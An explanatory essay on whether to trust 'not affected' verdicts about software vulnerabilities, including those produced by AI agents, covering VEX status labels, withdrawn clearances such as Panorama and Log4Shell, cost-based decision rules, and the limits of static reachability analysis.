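# Trusting an AI agent's claim that a system is not affected

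## What does "not affected" claim?

A software vulnerability is a flaw in a program that an attacker can use, for instance to read private data or crash a server. The Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) Program gives each publicly disclosed vulnerability an identifier, such as CVE-2014-0160, and publishes a record that describes the flaw and the versions that contain it. Many of these flaws are in libraries. Most developers use libraries that somebody else maintains for tasks such as encryption and image decoding. Each library becomes a dependency of the application, which inherits the library's flaws. When a new CVE record is published, everyone whose product contains the flawed component has to ask whether the flaw endangers the product too. If the answer is "not affected", they can leave the product alone. Both human analysts and AI agents now give that answer, and somebody has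 to decide whether to believe it.

Determining whether a vulnerability affects a product requires knowing what the product contains. A software bill of materials (SBOM) is a machine-readable list of a product's components, with their names, versions and suppliers. Tools such as Syft and Trivy generate one from source code or from a container image, which is an application packaged with the system files it needs. A scanner such as Grype or OSV-Scanner then compares the SBOM with a vulnerability database and raises an alert wherever a version number matches.

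A matching version number is weak evidence of danger. *SCARVA* (Barsch, Nogueira and colleagues, 2026) defines an application as affected when a path that an attacker controls leads from the exposed parts of the application to the vulnerable code, and the running program can enter a state that triggers the flaw. A scanner that matches version numbers checks neither condition. CVE records often don't help much either, because many omit the inputs and conditions that trigger the flaw.

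For *VEX-BENCH*, Shi, Tsien and colleagues (2026) had people with experience in software engineering and security label 75 cases from 35 open-source projects. Each case paired a project with a known flaw in one of its dependencies. The project was affected in only 29.3% of the cases. The cases were drawn from popular repositories, using proposed code changes that mentioned a CVE identifier and altered the list of dependencies, so the figure is not an estimate for software in general. Each label took a person roughly half an hour.

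Agents are attractive because each alert takes half an hour to handle. An AI agent here is a large language model inside an agent framework, the software that gives the model tools, files and memory. The model writes a command, the framework runs it and returns the output, and the model then issues another command or a final answer. This lets the agent search a code base, read an advisory on the web or compile a program. Shi and colleagues gave their agents only a project and a CVE identifier, without advisory text or a list of suspicious files. The median project had about 273,000 lines of code. The agent had to find out what the flaw was, locate the few places where the project used the library, and return a status, a reason and an account of its steps.

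### How VEX records the answer

The status and the reason come from an existing format, the Vulnerability Exploitability eXchange (VEX). A group hosted by the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) devised it, and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) later took over as host. NTIA's *Vulnerability-Exploitability eXchange (VEX)* (2021) introduced the format as a way for suppliers to spare their users from investigating flaws that cannot harm them. Large suppliers have since adopted it, including Microsoft, which began publishing VEX statements in October 2025 (Microsoft, 2025).

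A VEX statement assigns one of four statuses. "Affected" means the author recommends an action, and the statement must include that recommendation. "Fixed" means the listed versions contain a fix. "Under investigation" means nobody has determined yet whether the listed versions are affected. "Not affected" means the user doesn't need to do anything.

Each statement concerns exactly one vulnerability, so the question of whether a product is safe from a group of vulnerabilities may have no single answer. One use case in CISA's *Vulnerability Exploitability eXchange (VEX)* (2022) describes an invented product whose networking code derives from a library with 19 real vulnerabilities, known together as Ripple20. One version of the product is not affected by six of them, affected by five and fixed for three, while the supplier is still investigating the remaining five.

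CISA's *Minimum Requirements for Vulnerability Exploitability eXchange (VEX)* (2023) requires a statement to name the vulnerability, give or link to a description of it, name at least one product, and assign a status. The document containing the statement must include an identifier, a version number, an author, and the times it was issued and last updated. A not-affected claim should also include one of five standard justifications. If it has none, the author must explain in free text how or why the product is not affected.

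The author of a not-affected claim may add notes on how they determined the status, but these are optional. The author must be a person or an organisation, and is responsible for the content. Tools are named in a separate field, which is also optional. A supplier could therefore publish a claim produced by an AI agent without mentioning the agent or anything it did, and the claim would still be valid. The Go programming language project's scanner, govulncheck, writes VEX statements automatically and does fill in the tool field (Go, 2024).

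A valid document can offer very little support for a "not affected" claim. On 23 July 2024, the security team at Rancher, which makes software for managing containers, stated that version 0.0.38 of a package called support-bundle-kit was not affected by CVE-2017-11468, a flaw in a Docker library that the package includes. The only justification the team gave was the label "vulnerable_code_not_present". The label may well be right, but the team gave no evidence that readers could check.

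Other software acts on these labels. By default, DefectDojo, a platform companies use to track security findings, sets a finding to inactive when it imports a "not affected" claim, and keeps it active for "affected" and "under investigation". With that default, discussion of the finding ends unless somebody looks for it, although CISA wrote in 2022 that it did not intend a VEX status as "a discussion-ending declaration".

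### Four claims under one status

A claim of "not affected" can rest on any of four facts: the component is absent, the component is present without the vulnerable code, the code is present but the program never runs it, or the program runs the code but never with attacker-controlled input under conditions that trigger the flaw. The VEX justifications follow this order but split the last claim in two. The examples below come from CISA's *Vulnerability Exploitability eXchange (VEX)* (2022), which accompanies the use cases and covers only the justifications.

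| Claim | VEX justification | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The component is absent | component_not_present | A product in Python and Elixir contains no Java, so it cannot contain the Java library Log4j |
| The vulnerable code is absent | vulnerable_code_not_present | The compiler stripped out the vulnerable function |
| The code is unreachable | vulnerable_code_not_in_execute_path | An application uses the encryption library OpenSSL only for random numbers and never calls the flawed function |
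| The code is reachable, but no attacker can steer it | vulnerable_code_cannot_be_controlled_by_adversary | A hard-coded value keeps user input away from the vulnerable function |
| The code is reachable, but a built-in protection blocks the attack | inline_mitigations_already_exist | Other code cleans the input before it arrives |

The claims get harder to check further down the table. A reviewer can confirm that a component is absent by looking through what the supplier shipped. Docs.rs' *Enum Justification*, the reference page for a programming library that handles VEX files, rates absence as a "strong justification". A claim that code is unreachable covers every route through the program. An analyst can look for those routes in a call graph, a map of which functions can call which others, but the result is only as accurate as the map. CISA also warns against assuming a single path of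 execution, because an attacker may be able to divert it.

The claims in the last two rows of the table cover every input and every state. CISA distinguishes them with two examples about EternalBlue, a vulnerability in a Windows file-sharing service. In one product, the service's network ports are closed and the user cannot open them, so an attacker cannot influence the code. In the other, the port is open, but a firewall inside the device blocks access and the user cannot reconfigure it. The specification of OpenVEX, a compact version of the format, warns that either justification "could be difficult to prove conclusively". It adds that, for built-in protections, "History is littered with examples of mitigation bypasses".

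Even the strongest wording does not cover every attack. CISA excludes attacks that chain several vulnerabilities. It treats code as outside an attacker's control if they cannot control it "without exploiting at least one other vulnerability", and a built-in protection only has to stop known attack methods. A not-affected claim can therefore be correct even when an attacker breaks in by exploiting another vulnerability first and then using this one.

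People easily confuse these claims, partly because they all lead to the same verdict. An agent may find that an application never calls a function and report that the function is absent. The verdict is still correct for now, but the two reasons stop being true under different circumstances. A developer who adds one call makes an unreachable function reachable, while a function that the compiler removed stays absent until somebody changes the build. Of the 53 not-affected cases in Shi and colleagues' collection, 38 were due to unreachable code and the other 15 to configuration, missing code or the environment in which the project ran.

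### Heartbleed in nginx, Brotli in MongoDB

Two public cases from Barsch and colleagues, who built a collection of them to test agents, show the two verdicts side by side.

The first is nginx 1.4.7, a web server, with OpenSSL 1.0.1f. That version of OpenSSL contains Heartbleed (CVE-2014-0160). It does not check the stated length of a message against the data received, so a remote attacker can read memory beyond the end of the message. Version 1.0.1g added the check. Barsch and colleagues label this nginx as affected, and both of their conditions hold. An attacker can reach the vulnerable code through any encrypted web connection the server accepts, and the build supports the "heartbeat" messages in which the flaw lies.

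Even here, the version number of nginx would not have been enough to tell whether the system was affected. The label applies to the original Windows program, which came with its own copy of OpenSSL 1.0.1f. Someone who built nginx 1.4.7 with OpenSSL 1.0.1g would have the same web server without the Heartbleed vulnerability.

The second case is the database server MongoDB 8.2.6 with a copy of the compression library Brotli older than version 1.0.8. These old versions of Brotli contain a buffer overflow, CVE-2020-36846, so the library can write past the end of the memory set aside for its output. It is reasonable for a scanner that compares versions to raise an alert. But MongoDB chooses the compression method for network messages from a list in its settings, and the default list, "snappy, zstd, zlib", does not include Brotli. Under the standard settings the server never uses the vulnerable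 decompression routine on those messages, and Barsch and colleagues label the case not affected.

They also describe the Brotli code in MongoDB as reachable, yet conclude that no attacker-controlled path leads to it. Both statements can be true only if "reachable" means reachable under some configuration and the conclusion applies to the default one. The claim "MongoDB 8.2.6 is not affected by CVE-2020-36846" is therefore incomplete unless it specifies the configuration.

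None of the five standard VEX labels fits a verdict that rests on a default setting, unless the author writes the default into the description of the product. The compressor list is such a setting, and an operator can change it on the command line or in a configuration file. CISA allows the label for built-in protections only where the user cannot configure or disable them, and its closed-port example specifies that the user cannot open the port. "Not in execute path" requires that the application never run the code. Alrich (2023), a member of the VEX working group, asked more generally whether a supplier should call a product affected if a flaw becomes exploitable only when a user changes a default setting. By Alrich's account, the group had discussed this question a good deal, but nobody had done so in print.

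It is less clear what a changed setting would do in MongoDB itself. MongoDB's *Network Compression*, a page of the manual for one of its client libraries, lists only Snappy, zlib and Zstandard (zstd), so an operator may not be able to select Brotli by adding its name. If the server cannot select Brotli under any settings, the not-affected claim is safer than the stated reason suggests, and the statement ought to give that stronger reason. MongoDB's *Wire Compression in Drivers* requires a client to pick a compressor that is also on the server's list, but an attacker can ignore that rule, so the argument has to rest on what the server accepts.

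The claim can also go stale when a new version is released. MongoDB has added compressors over time: according to its *Data Compression*, Snappy arrived in version 3.4, zlib in 3.6 and zstd in 4.2. It has also changed the defaults. According to MongoDB's *networkMessageCompressors should default to both snappy and zlib*, a development ticket resolved for version 4.1.2, this was for convenience, since many client libraries could handle only zlib. Whoever makes the next such change will probably not be thinking about an old not-affected claim. If a later release added Brotli to the list and still shipped the old library, the claim would remain true of 8.2.6 but be false of the new release.

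CISA warns of the same problem in its use cases. A supplier may declare all versions of a product not affected by the Log4j flaw because the product is written in Rust and uses no Java. "All versions" includes future ones, so the statement becomes misleading if the supplier later rewrites the product in Java without updating the statement. OpenVEX guards against this with a timestamp, defined as the time at which the author knew the information to be true. Under OpenVEX, a statement without a timestamp is useless.

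### One example against every execution

The two cases also differ in what it takes to establish them. Let E(v, c) be the set of all executions of a product in version v with configuration c, over every input that an attacker could supply. Then:

- affected: there is some execution in E(v, c) that triggers the flaw;
- not affected: no execution in E(v, c) triggers the flaw.

A single working example is enough to show that a product is affected. If someone sends a harmless test message to their own nginx server and it returns memory it should not have, that proves the server is affected, regardless of how they found the message or how many other messages did nothing. The example must run against the product, because a trigger that works on the library alone only confirms what was already in the CVE record.

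"Not affected" is a claim about the whole set of executions, which is usually too large to search. A 16-byte message can take 2^128 different values, and trying them all at a billion tests a second would take about 10^22 years. People instead look for a fact about the program that rules out all the executions at once. For example, a function that is not in the file cannot run, whatever the input. This is why the claims at the top of the table are much easier to defend than those at the bottom.

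Turning on a feature without disturbing the rest of the system adds executions to E(v, c) and removes none. A system that was already affected therefore remains affected, but a "not affected" claim has to be established again for the new executions.

Barsch and colleagues write that security researchers consider proof of non-exploitability an unsolvable problem. That is too strong for a product that doesn't contain the vulnerable code, since the proof can be short, but it fairly describes practice for reachable code in a large C or C++ program. Barsch and colleagues settle for something weaker than proof, which is a list of evidence, such as a fixed version, an unreachable operation or an unmet condition, for a human analyst to weigh.

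Often an agent doesn't have such a fact, only a search that found nothing. That may be because there was nothing to find, or because the agent gave up early, missed a path, or tested a build that differed from the real one. Barsch and colleagues make this point about benchmarks that score agents by the exploits they produce, where a failure to exploit looks exactly like a correct negative.

A failed attempt is still some evidence that the system is not affected. Let p be the chance, before the attempt, that the system is affected, and r the chance that the attempt succeeds if it is. After a failure, the chance that the system is affected is p(1 − r) / (1 − pr). Suppose p is 29.3%, the share of Shi and colleagues' cases in which the project was affected. If the agent finds a working trigger in half of affected systems, a failure leaves a 17% chance that the system is affected. If it finds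 one in 90% of them, the chance is 4%. The strength of this evidence therefore depends on r, but CISA's minimum requirements have no field for r.

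## Is a wrong "not affected" worse than a false alarm?

Whether a 4% chance of being wrong is acceptable depends on the consequences of a mistake. The mistake could be a false alarm, which is a report that an unaffected system is affected, or a wrong clearance, which is a "not affected" claim about an affected system.

The analyst who has to investigate a false alarm also discovers the mistake, finds that the program never uses the vulnerable code, and closes the case. A wrong "not affected" prompts no such investigation. Zięba-Kozarzewski and Grzegorzewski (2026), in *When Static Reachability Says No*, call a "not reachable" verdict "an instruction to stop looking", and DefectDojo automates this when it sets a finding to inactive. The mistake then survives until an attack, an outsider or a second look by the verdict's author exposes it.

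Some false alarms go unnoticed too. A team that updates a library without investigating never learns that the update was unnecessary, but at least it ends up with the fixed version.

Publishing the verdict makes a wrong "not affected" even worse compared with a false alarm. When a supplier wrongly announces that its product is not affected, its customers close their alerts and nobody investigates, whereas every customer who investigates a false alarm has a chance to notice the mistake.

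### Clearances that companies withdrew

Log4Shell (CVE-2021-44228) is a flaw in the Java logging library Log4j that lets an attacker who can get text into a log message run code on the machine. The firewall maker Palo Alto Networks (2021) published an advisory about it on 10 December 2021. Later that day it added that Panorama, its appliance for managing firewalls and collecting their logs, was "confirmed to be unaffected". On 13 December it changed the status to "under investigation", and on 15 December it confirmed that attackers could run code on some versions. It released fixes on 20 December. The advisory wrongly listed Panorama as unaffected for just over three days, and customers waited nearly five days for the right answer.

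Panorama includes the search engine Elasticsearch, which uses Log4j. According to Palo Alto Networks' *Impact of Log4j Vulnerabilities*, versions 9.0, 9.1 and 10.0 were affected, but only in certain operating modes, and versions 8.1 and 10.1 were not affected. The company's product security team did the evaluation, so people made the mistake, not an AI agent. The company knew of no attacks on Panorama through the flaw. The document's revision history doesn't explain the first verdict or why the company rechecked it. Log4Shell had the whole industry's attention at the time, and the company might not have rechecked a more obscure flaw.

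Customers who had read the first verdict also had to learn that it had changed. CERT-EU, the cybersecurity service of the EU institutions, issued *Security Advisory 2021-071* (2021) on 16 December to pass on the news about Panorama, and revised it five days later.

Software can still misread the corrected version. Palo Alto Networks' current VEX file, generated in April 2026, lists "PAN-OS All" among the products known not to be affected. PAN-OS is the operating system of both the firewalls and Panorama. The web page limits that entry to firewalls and one other appliance, but the product entry in the file does not. A program that reads only the product entries could therefore report a vulnerable Panorama as not affected.

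On 3 January 2018, the chip maker AMD said there was "near zero risk" to its processors from the second variant of Spectre, a family of flaws that let one program read another's data. It added that nobody had demonstrated the variant on its chips, as Fortune (2018) reported. According to CRN's *AMD Backtracks On 'Near Zero Risk' Processor Claims*, a spokesperson also said AMD did not need to release any updates. On 11 January, AMD said the variant did apply to its processors and promised patches. "Near zero risk" is weaker than "not affected", and this flaw is in hardware, but AMD relied on a familiar kind of evidence, that people had looked for an attack and had not found one yet.

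A wrong "fixed" does the same damage as a wrong "not affected". Zyxel issued a patch for its GS1900 network switches in June 2026. *Zyxel Switch Patch Missed Flaw Behind Wave of Attacks* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the security firm Binarly later found the patch did not block the exploit attackers had used against 996 switches. Anyone who had installed the patch and closed the alert had no reason to check the switch again.

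We know about these cases because somebody found the mistake. We can't use them to estimate how common wrong clearances are, because the ones nobody has found are missing from the record.

A negative verdict can stay open to challenge. The maintainers of curl, a tool and library for transferring data, now assess less severe vulnerability reports in public. If they decide that a report describes no vulnerability, they label it "vuln:NONE" and leave it public. In *Scrutinize our assessments*, Stenberg (2026), who leads the project, promises to reassess if someone makes a convincing objection. These verdicts concern flaws in curl itself, but a supplier could treat its not-affected claims the same way.

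### When to clear a case

Decision theory has a standard rule for weighing two kinds of mistake. *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) states it for programs that sort cases into classes. For each option, the program multiplies the loss from each possible outcome by that outcome's probability and adds the results, then chooses the option with the lowest total. This can mean acting as if something unlikely were true. In Elkan's example, a bank refuses a large card payment even though it is most likely legitimate.

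Let p be the chance that a system is affected, A the cost of a needless investigation, and M the cost of a miss. Clearing the system costs pM on average, and investigating it costs (1 − p)A. Clearing is cheaper when pM < (1 − p)A, which rearranges to

p < A / (A + M).

If a miss is 99 times as bad as a needless investigation, M = 99A and the limit is 1%, so an analyst who is 98% sure that a system is not affected should still investigate it. The 4% at the start of this section is the chance that a system is affected after a failed search by an agent that finds a working trigger in 90% of affected systems. That is four times the limit. Starting from the same 29.3% chance, the agent would need to find a trigger in about 98% of affected systems for a failed search to bring the chance below 1%.

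M is easy to get wrong. Elkan warns that all costs must be measured from the same baseline, and shows that a well-known data set on German bank loans breaks this rule. The data set treats refusing a bad customer as free and refusing a good one as a loss, although the bank's cash flow is the same in both cases. The equivalent mistake here would be forgetting that an investigation takes time even when the system turns out to be affected. M should therefore be the loss from missing the flaw, minus the investigation and repair work that the team would have had to do anyway.

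If an investigation takes half an hour, as it did for the people who labelled Shi and colleagues' cases, M = 99A is about 50 hours of work. A serious break-in can easily cause a larger loss than that, but attackers don't break into every vulnerable system. If a break-in would cause a loss equal to 5,000 hours of work and has a 1% chance of happening, the expected loss is again 50 hours.

M also varies between systems. A flaw matters more on a public web server than on a test machine with no network connection. A supplier usually can't see this difference. Stenberg (2026), in *a CVE dispute*, writes that the curl team doesn't know how people use curl, so it grades a flaw's severity without considering that. Customers with very different values of M likewise receive the same published not-affected claim, and those with the most to lose may reasonably want to check it themselves.

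### What false alarms cost

A policy of never clearing anything would avoid every miss, but it would leave every false alarm in place. Zhou, Dacier and Konstantinou (2025), in *A Reality Check on SBOM-based Vulnerability Management*, measured how many false alarms that would mean. They made accurate SBOMs for open-source projects in Python, Rust, Ruby and PHP and ran two scanners, Grype and Trivy, on them. They then checked every alert in 16 of the projects by hand. Of 113 alerts, they confirmed nine, so 92.0% were false. Twelve of the 16 projects had no confirmed alerts. In one Ruby project, ten of the alerts came from a single library whose flawed modules the project never loaded.

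Next, Zhou and colleagues checked whether the projects used the vulnerable functions. This left 42 alerts, including all nine real ones. They report that the check removed 61.9% of the false alarms, but by their counts it removed 71 of 104, or 68%. At half an hour per alert, that saves about 35 hours of work.

The saving is worthwhile only if the check drops almost no real cases. If just one of the 71 dropped alerts had been real, 1.4% of the clearances would have been wrong, which is above the 1% limit. Nine real cases are too few to show that the check would stay within that limit elsewhere, because a check that drops a quarter of all real cases would still keep all nine about one time in 13. Zhou and colleagues also confirmed alerts partly by searching for uses of the vulnerable functions, so the check and the labels are based on much the same evidence.

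Still, I think the best argument for their side is that false alarms cause misses.

Suppose a team has time to investigate 42 of the 113 alerts. If it picks them at random, it will reach about three of the nine real ones on average. If it runs the function check first, it will reach all nine. When a team has more alerts than time, A is therefore more than half an hour's pay, because the analyst could have used that time to find real cases.

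Zhou and colleagues also warn of alert fatigue, in which people who see too many warnings start to ignore them. They did not measure it in developers, and they cite a US health-care agency for it.

There is better evidence of plain overload. *From suspicion to published curl CVE* (Stenberg, 2025) described a team of seven that received three or four vulnerability reports a week. Most were wrong, yet assessing one took from hours to several days and usually involved several people. By October 2026, about ten reports were arriving each day (Stenberg, *Daniel's week, October 24, 2026*, 2026). Stenberg wrote in *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open* (2026) that all the key maintainers felt "strained, overloaded". These were reports of new flaws, not scanner alerts, but the team also had to find the real ones. It could not ignore the reports, which had left it with thirteen confirmed vulnerabilities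 to handle.

Acting on a false alarm can do more harm than investigating it. Before the fixes for Panorama were ready, Palo Alto Networks offered a workaround that disabled logging and reporting and erased the logs stored on the appliance. A customer who applied it to an unaffected Panorama would have lost those logs for nothing.

A needless update does less harm than a missed vulnerability, but there can be a great many needless updates. Mir, Keshani and Proksch (2023), in *On the Effect of Transitivity and Granularity on Vulnerability Propagation*, studied packages in Maven, a public repository of Java software. About 1.1 million package releases depended on something with a known vulnerability, directly or through other packages. The researchers found a chain of calls that led to vulnerable code in only 1.2% of them. For one flaw in the networking library Netty, they found such a chain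 in 90 of 142,177 releases.

Mir and colleagues nevertheless argue that misses are "more expensive and dangerous" in security analysis, because a miss can harm users and their organisations, while an expert can review a false alarm by hand. They also cite Nielsen and colleagues for the opposite view, that a few misses are probably better than a large number of false alarms. The two views are compatible, because the answer depends on how many false alarms are compared with each miss. If a miss is 99 times as bad as a false alarm (M = 99A), one miss is worse than 98 false alarms and better than 100. Mir and colleagues did not measure how bad either error is.

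### What share of clearances is wrong?

To apply the cost rule to a batch of clearances, one needs the false omission rate, which is the number of wrong clearances divided by the number of all clearances. It is easy to confuse with the miss rate, which divides the number of wrong clearances by the number of all affected systems. In a teaching example from Orange Data Mining, a data-analysis software project, seven of 16 patients are sick. Ten patients get a drug, and one of the six who do not is sick. This gives a miss rate of 1/7 and a false omission rate of 1/6.

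The false omission rate depends on how common affected systems are. Let b be the share of systems that are affected, r the tool's recall (the share of affected systems that it finds), and s the share of unaffected systems that it correctly clears. Then

false omission rate = b(1 − r) / (b(1 − r) + (1 − b)s).

The table shows how an imaginary tool with r and s both at 90% would perform on 10,000 cases. It uses three values of b: the share of affected projects in Shi and colleagues' collection, the share of real alerts in Zhou and colleagues' sample, and the share of flagged Maven releases in which Mir and colleagues found a path to vulnerable code.

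| Share affected | Wrong clearances | Correct clearances | False omission rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 29.3% | 293 | 6,363 | 4.4% |
| 8.0% | 80 | 8,280 | 0.96% |
| 1.2% | 12 | 8,892 | 0.13% |

The same tool is well over the 1% limit in the first row, just under it in the second and far below it in the third, so a false omission rate measured on one collection of cases can't be assumed to hold for another. Elkan proves a formula for adjusting probabilities to a new base rate, but it assumes nothing else has changed. That assumption is doubtful if, say, a tool tested on small Ruby projects is then used on large C++ servers.

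A tool can also have a low false omission rate without detecting anything. If it clears every case without looking, its recall is zero and its false omission rate is the share of systems that are affected. For the Netty flaw, that rate would be 0.06%, and the tool would wrongly clear all 90 releases that can reach the vulnerable code. With M = 99A, the cost rule would favour this over investigating every release, since the 90 misses would cost 8,910A and the needless investigations would cost 142,087A. But the rule as stated compares only clearing a case with investigating it in full. A cheap automatic check that picked out most of the 90 could be better than either.

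## What can static analysis prove about unreachable code?

Reachability analysis automatically checks whether a program can ever run the vulnerable code in its libraries. It is usually static, meaning it examines the code without running it. If it finds no route from the start of the program to the vulnerable code, the supplier can publish a not-affected claim with the label "vulnerable_code_not_in_execute_path".

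The definition of "reachable" varies between tools. According to GitLab's manual page *Static reachability analysis*, a package is reachable if the application imports it. That is a weak test for a large library. In *From Noise to Signal*, Pu, Ying and Gu (2026) found 396,112 package versions on npm, the main registry of JavaScript packages, that depended directly on a copy of the library lodash with the flaw CVE-2021-23337. Two-thirds imported lodash, but only 2.9% called the vulnerable function. The rest of this section is about tools that look for individual functions.

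### From a CVE to a verdict

The analysis first needs a list of vulnerable functions. Zhou and colleagues point out that most advisories don't provide one in machine-readable form. Go's vulnerability database does. On 12 Go projects, checking for calls to the listed functions cut the number of reported vulnerabilities from 121 to 31.

Without a list of the vulnerable functions, somebody has to identify them, often from the code change that fixed the flaw. *Hidden Amplifiers* (2026) describes an attempt to automate this for 45 advisories. The program extracted function names for 31, and 84% of those names were right.

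The function that a developer changed may also be the wrong one to look for. *On the Effectiveness of Function-Level Vulnerability Detectors for Inter-Procedural Vulnerabilities* (2024) distinguishes functions that need a patch from functions in which the flaw is triggered. For example, a fix might add a check to the function that reads an image's size, while the overflow happens in the function that draws the image. *Mono* (2025) analyzed 4,467 CVEs and found that the root cause lay entirely inside the patched function in only 11% of cases. Leaving a relevant function out of the search can lead to a wrong clearance, while including functions the developer only tidied up leads to false alarms.

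Static analysis can fail even at finding the right library in the program. The pipeline in *CAPE* (2026) looks for a component by its exact name, then by part of the name, and treats a component with no match as absent from the call graph. But Python developers install "beautifulsoup4" and import it as "bs4", so matching on names alone could miss a library that the program uses often.

Next, the analyst chooses the entry points, which are the functions where execution can begin. For an application, this is usually the main function. A library has no main function, so analysts often start from every function that other programs may call. Zięba-Kozarzewski and Grzegorzewski started from functions named "main" and from the code that each Python file runs when it loads. This did not suit fabric, a Python project that starts through a command declared in its package metadata. From those entry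 points, even a hand-built call graph reached only 1 of fabric's 81 functions. The researchers therefore left fabric out of their tests, but an automatic pipeline could have reported almost all of its code as unreachable.

Choosing too many entry points can make unreachable code appear reachable. *CAPE*'s pipeline removes test files before it searches for a path, because they tend to import every public function of a program.

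The tool then builds the call graph, with an arrow from each function to those it can call. The graph should cover the libraries as well as the application, but this can be too much work for the tool. In *JARVIS*, Huang, Yan and colleagues (2023) ran PyCG, a call-graph tool for Python, on six applications together with their libraries. The applications had at most 5,000 lines each, but the libraries brought the total to more than 100,000. PyCG failed on all six, by exceeding 24 hours, running out of memory or crashing.

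Searching the finished graph is easy. The tool starts at the entry points, follows every arrow and marks each function it reaches. If it marks a vulnerable function, it can print the chain of calls that leads there. A "not reachable" verdict comes with no chain to check, because it depends on the whole graph.

Tools also differ in how they report a missing path. *CAPE*'s pipeline treats the component as not exploitable. *ATLANTIS* (2025) describes a more cautious system, which reports "Certain" if it finds a path made only of direct calls, "Possible" if every path includes a call that it had to infer, and "Unlikely" if it finds no path. Zięba-Kozarzewski and Grzegorzewski's tool changes "not reachable" to "unknown" when the graph looks incomplete around the function. According to the security company Socket's *Reachability Analysis Changelog* (2026), its commercial tool began on 19 November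 2026 to report "unknown" instead of "unreachable" for vulnerable code in a Java library that it could not analyse.

### A function stored in a variable

The invented program below opens a file. The library functions `decode` and `pack` each contain a known vulnerability. Nothing calls `save_copy`, a leftover from an older version.

```
def show_text(data):   print(data)
def show_image(data):  decode(data)    # vulnerable
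def save_copy(data):   pack(data)      # vulnerable

def main(data):
    handler = show_text
    if data.startswith("IMG"):
        handler = show_image
    handler(data)
```

The last line calls whichever function the variable `handler` holds. For a file that starts with "IMG", that is `show_image`, which calls `decode`. The program can therefore run `decode` but never `pack`. What a tool reports depends on how it treats that line:

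| Treatment of `handler(data)` | `decode` | `pack` |
|---|---|---|
| Ignore the call | not reachable (wrong) | not reachable |
| Link it to every function that takes one argument | reachable | reachable (wrong) |
| Work out which functions `handler` can hold | reachable | not reachable |

Let R be the set of functions that some execution can run, and A the set that the analysis marks as reachable. The analysis is sound if A contains all of R, and precise if A contains few functions outside R. Ignoring the call is unsound, and here it would wrongly clear `decode`. Linking the call to every candidate is sound for this program but imprecise, and it raises a false alarm about `pack`.

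Meyer warns in *Soundness and Completeness* that whether an analysis counts as sound or complete depends on what it is for. A style checker that wrongly reports code as unreachable has raised a false alarm, but if a compiler makes the same mistake and deletes the code, its analysis is unsound. A not-affected claim is like the compiler's case, because people act on the belief that the code never runs.

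The third treatment gets both answers right, but it takes more work, and real tools often do only part of it. In an example Huang and colleagues give from bpytop, a resource monitor, one variable holds different classes at different times. PyCG ignores statement order, so it linked a call through that variable to three functions when only one could run.

### Why no tool can be right about every program

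No tool can correctly determine, for every program, whether `decode` is reachable. Suppose such a tool, T, existed. Someone could write a program that runs T on the program's own code, then calls `decode` only if T's answer is "not reachable". That answer would be wrong because the program would then call `decode`, and the answer "reachable" would be wrong because the program would never call it. Rice's theorem extends this result to every non-trivial question about what programs do when they run.

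This means that a tool meant to work on all programs must sometimes give a wrong answer, give no answer or run forever. A tool can still be right about a particular program, as Meyer points out about the similar question of whether a program ever finishes.

When a sound tool can't determine which function a call will run, it includes every function that might be the target. This over-approximation can cause false alarms but can't hide a real path, so a "not reachable" result remains reliable.

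The simplest sound tool marks every function as reachable, so it never rules any out as unreachable. Meyer writes that "false alarms kill an analyzer", because people won't sift through them. Toolmakers therefore have a strong reason to leave out doubtful calls.

### Calls that tools miss

Reflection lets a Java program choose a class or function by name while it runs. Rafieian, Hicks and Wei (2026), in *Agentic Root Cause Reasoning and Localization of Unsoundness in Static Call Graph*, give a very small example. The program stores the text "Target" in a variable, looks up the class with that name, creates an object of that class and calls its `hello` function. OPAL, a widely used research tool, misses the call to `hello` even with all its reflection settings on. OPAL can resolve a class name written directly in the lookup, but not one stored in a variable, even when a person could see the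 value on the line above. It doesn't warn the user that it failed to resolve the name.

Java programs can use reflection to call methods by name. Li, Tan and Xue (2017) note in *Understanding and Analyzing Java Reflection* that in real programs the names may come from a configuration file or the internet, or the program may store them in encrypted form. In those cases the code alone doesn't determine which method will run.

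JavaScript has similar features. A program can load a module or call a function by a name it computes at run time. Pu and colleagues ran the tests for gulp, a JavaScript build tool, and recorded five function calls by computed name. Both tools they compared missed all five.

Frameworks cause trouble because they reverse the usual direction of calls. A developer gives a web framework a function, and the framework calls it whenever a request arrives. If the tool has analysed only the application, it finds the function but nothing that calls it. In a web application, such functions often handle an attacker's input.

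A program can also pass functions and classes as ordinary values, as in the invented example. Zięba-Kozarzewski and Grzegorzewski found this in Sublist3r, a Python program that looks up a website's subdomains. Its main function makes a list of search-engine classes, then creates an object from each. Most of the calls missing from their graph came from this construct.

Other calls don't look like calls. In Python, reading what looks like a stored value can run a function, and a `with` block runs one function when it begins and another when it ends. Both kinds were among the most common missing calls in asciinema, a program for recording terminal sessions.

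A tool that models the standard library incompletely can also miss calls in the application. OPAL doesn't model a Java function that returns all the values of a given type. In one program that Rafieian and colleagues studied, OPAL therefore treated the resulting collection as empty and missed the calls on its members. In another, the Java tool Soot could not determine the type of network connection a library function returned. When a coding agent rewrote that one step to name the type directly, Soot found 31 calls it had missed.

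It is hard to find all these gaps with small test programs. Rafieian and colleagues looked for calls that happened when a program ran but were missing from its call graph. Only 2.9% of the missing calls in real programs had a cause that they also found in a suite of small test programs. A tool could therefore pass the whole suite and still miss most of these calls.

### Leaving features out on purpose

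Many of these omissions are deliberate. Livshits, Sridharan, Smaragdakis and colleagues (2015), in *In Defense of Soundiness*, wrote that every realistic tool they knew of for analysing whole programs made unsound choices on purpose. Designers usually know how to treat a difficult feature soundly, by assuming that it can do anything. But that assumption adds so many false paths that the results become useless, and the tool may not be able to process all the paths.

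Livshits and colleagues call an analysis "soundy" if it treats most of the language soundly but leaves out a few specific features that experts know about. A soundy tool for JavaScript might assume that `eval`, which runs text as code, does nothing unless the tool can determine the text in advance. Their list of commonly ignored features also includes reflection in Java and C#, and pointer arithmetic in C and C++. They ask researchers to say which features an analysis leaves out and to measure the effect on the programs they test. An analysis that is sound except for `eval` offers little assurance if nearly every large program uses `eval`.

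I find the case for disclosure convincing, but Livshits and colleagues also list security analyses among the uses that can tolerate unsoundness. That is reasonable for a tool that looks for new bugs, because it helps its users even if it misses some. But a tool that rules out vulnerabilities is useful only if people can rely on its negative answers, and unsoundness makes those answers unreliable.

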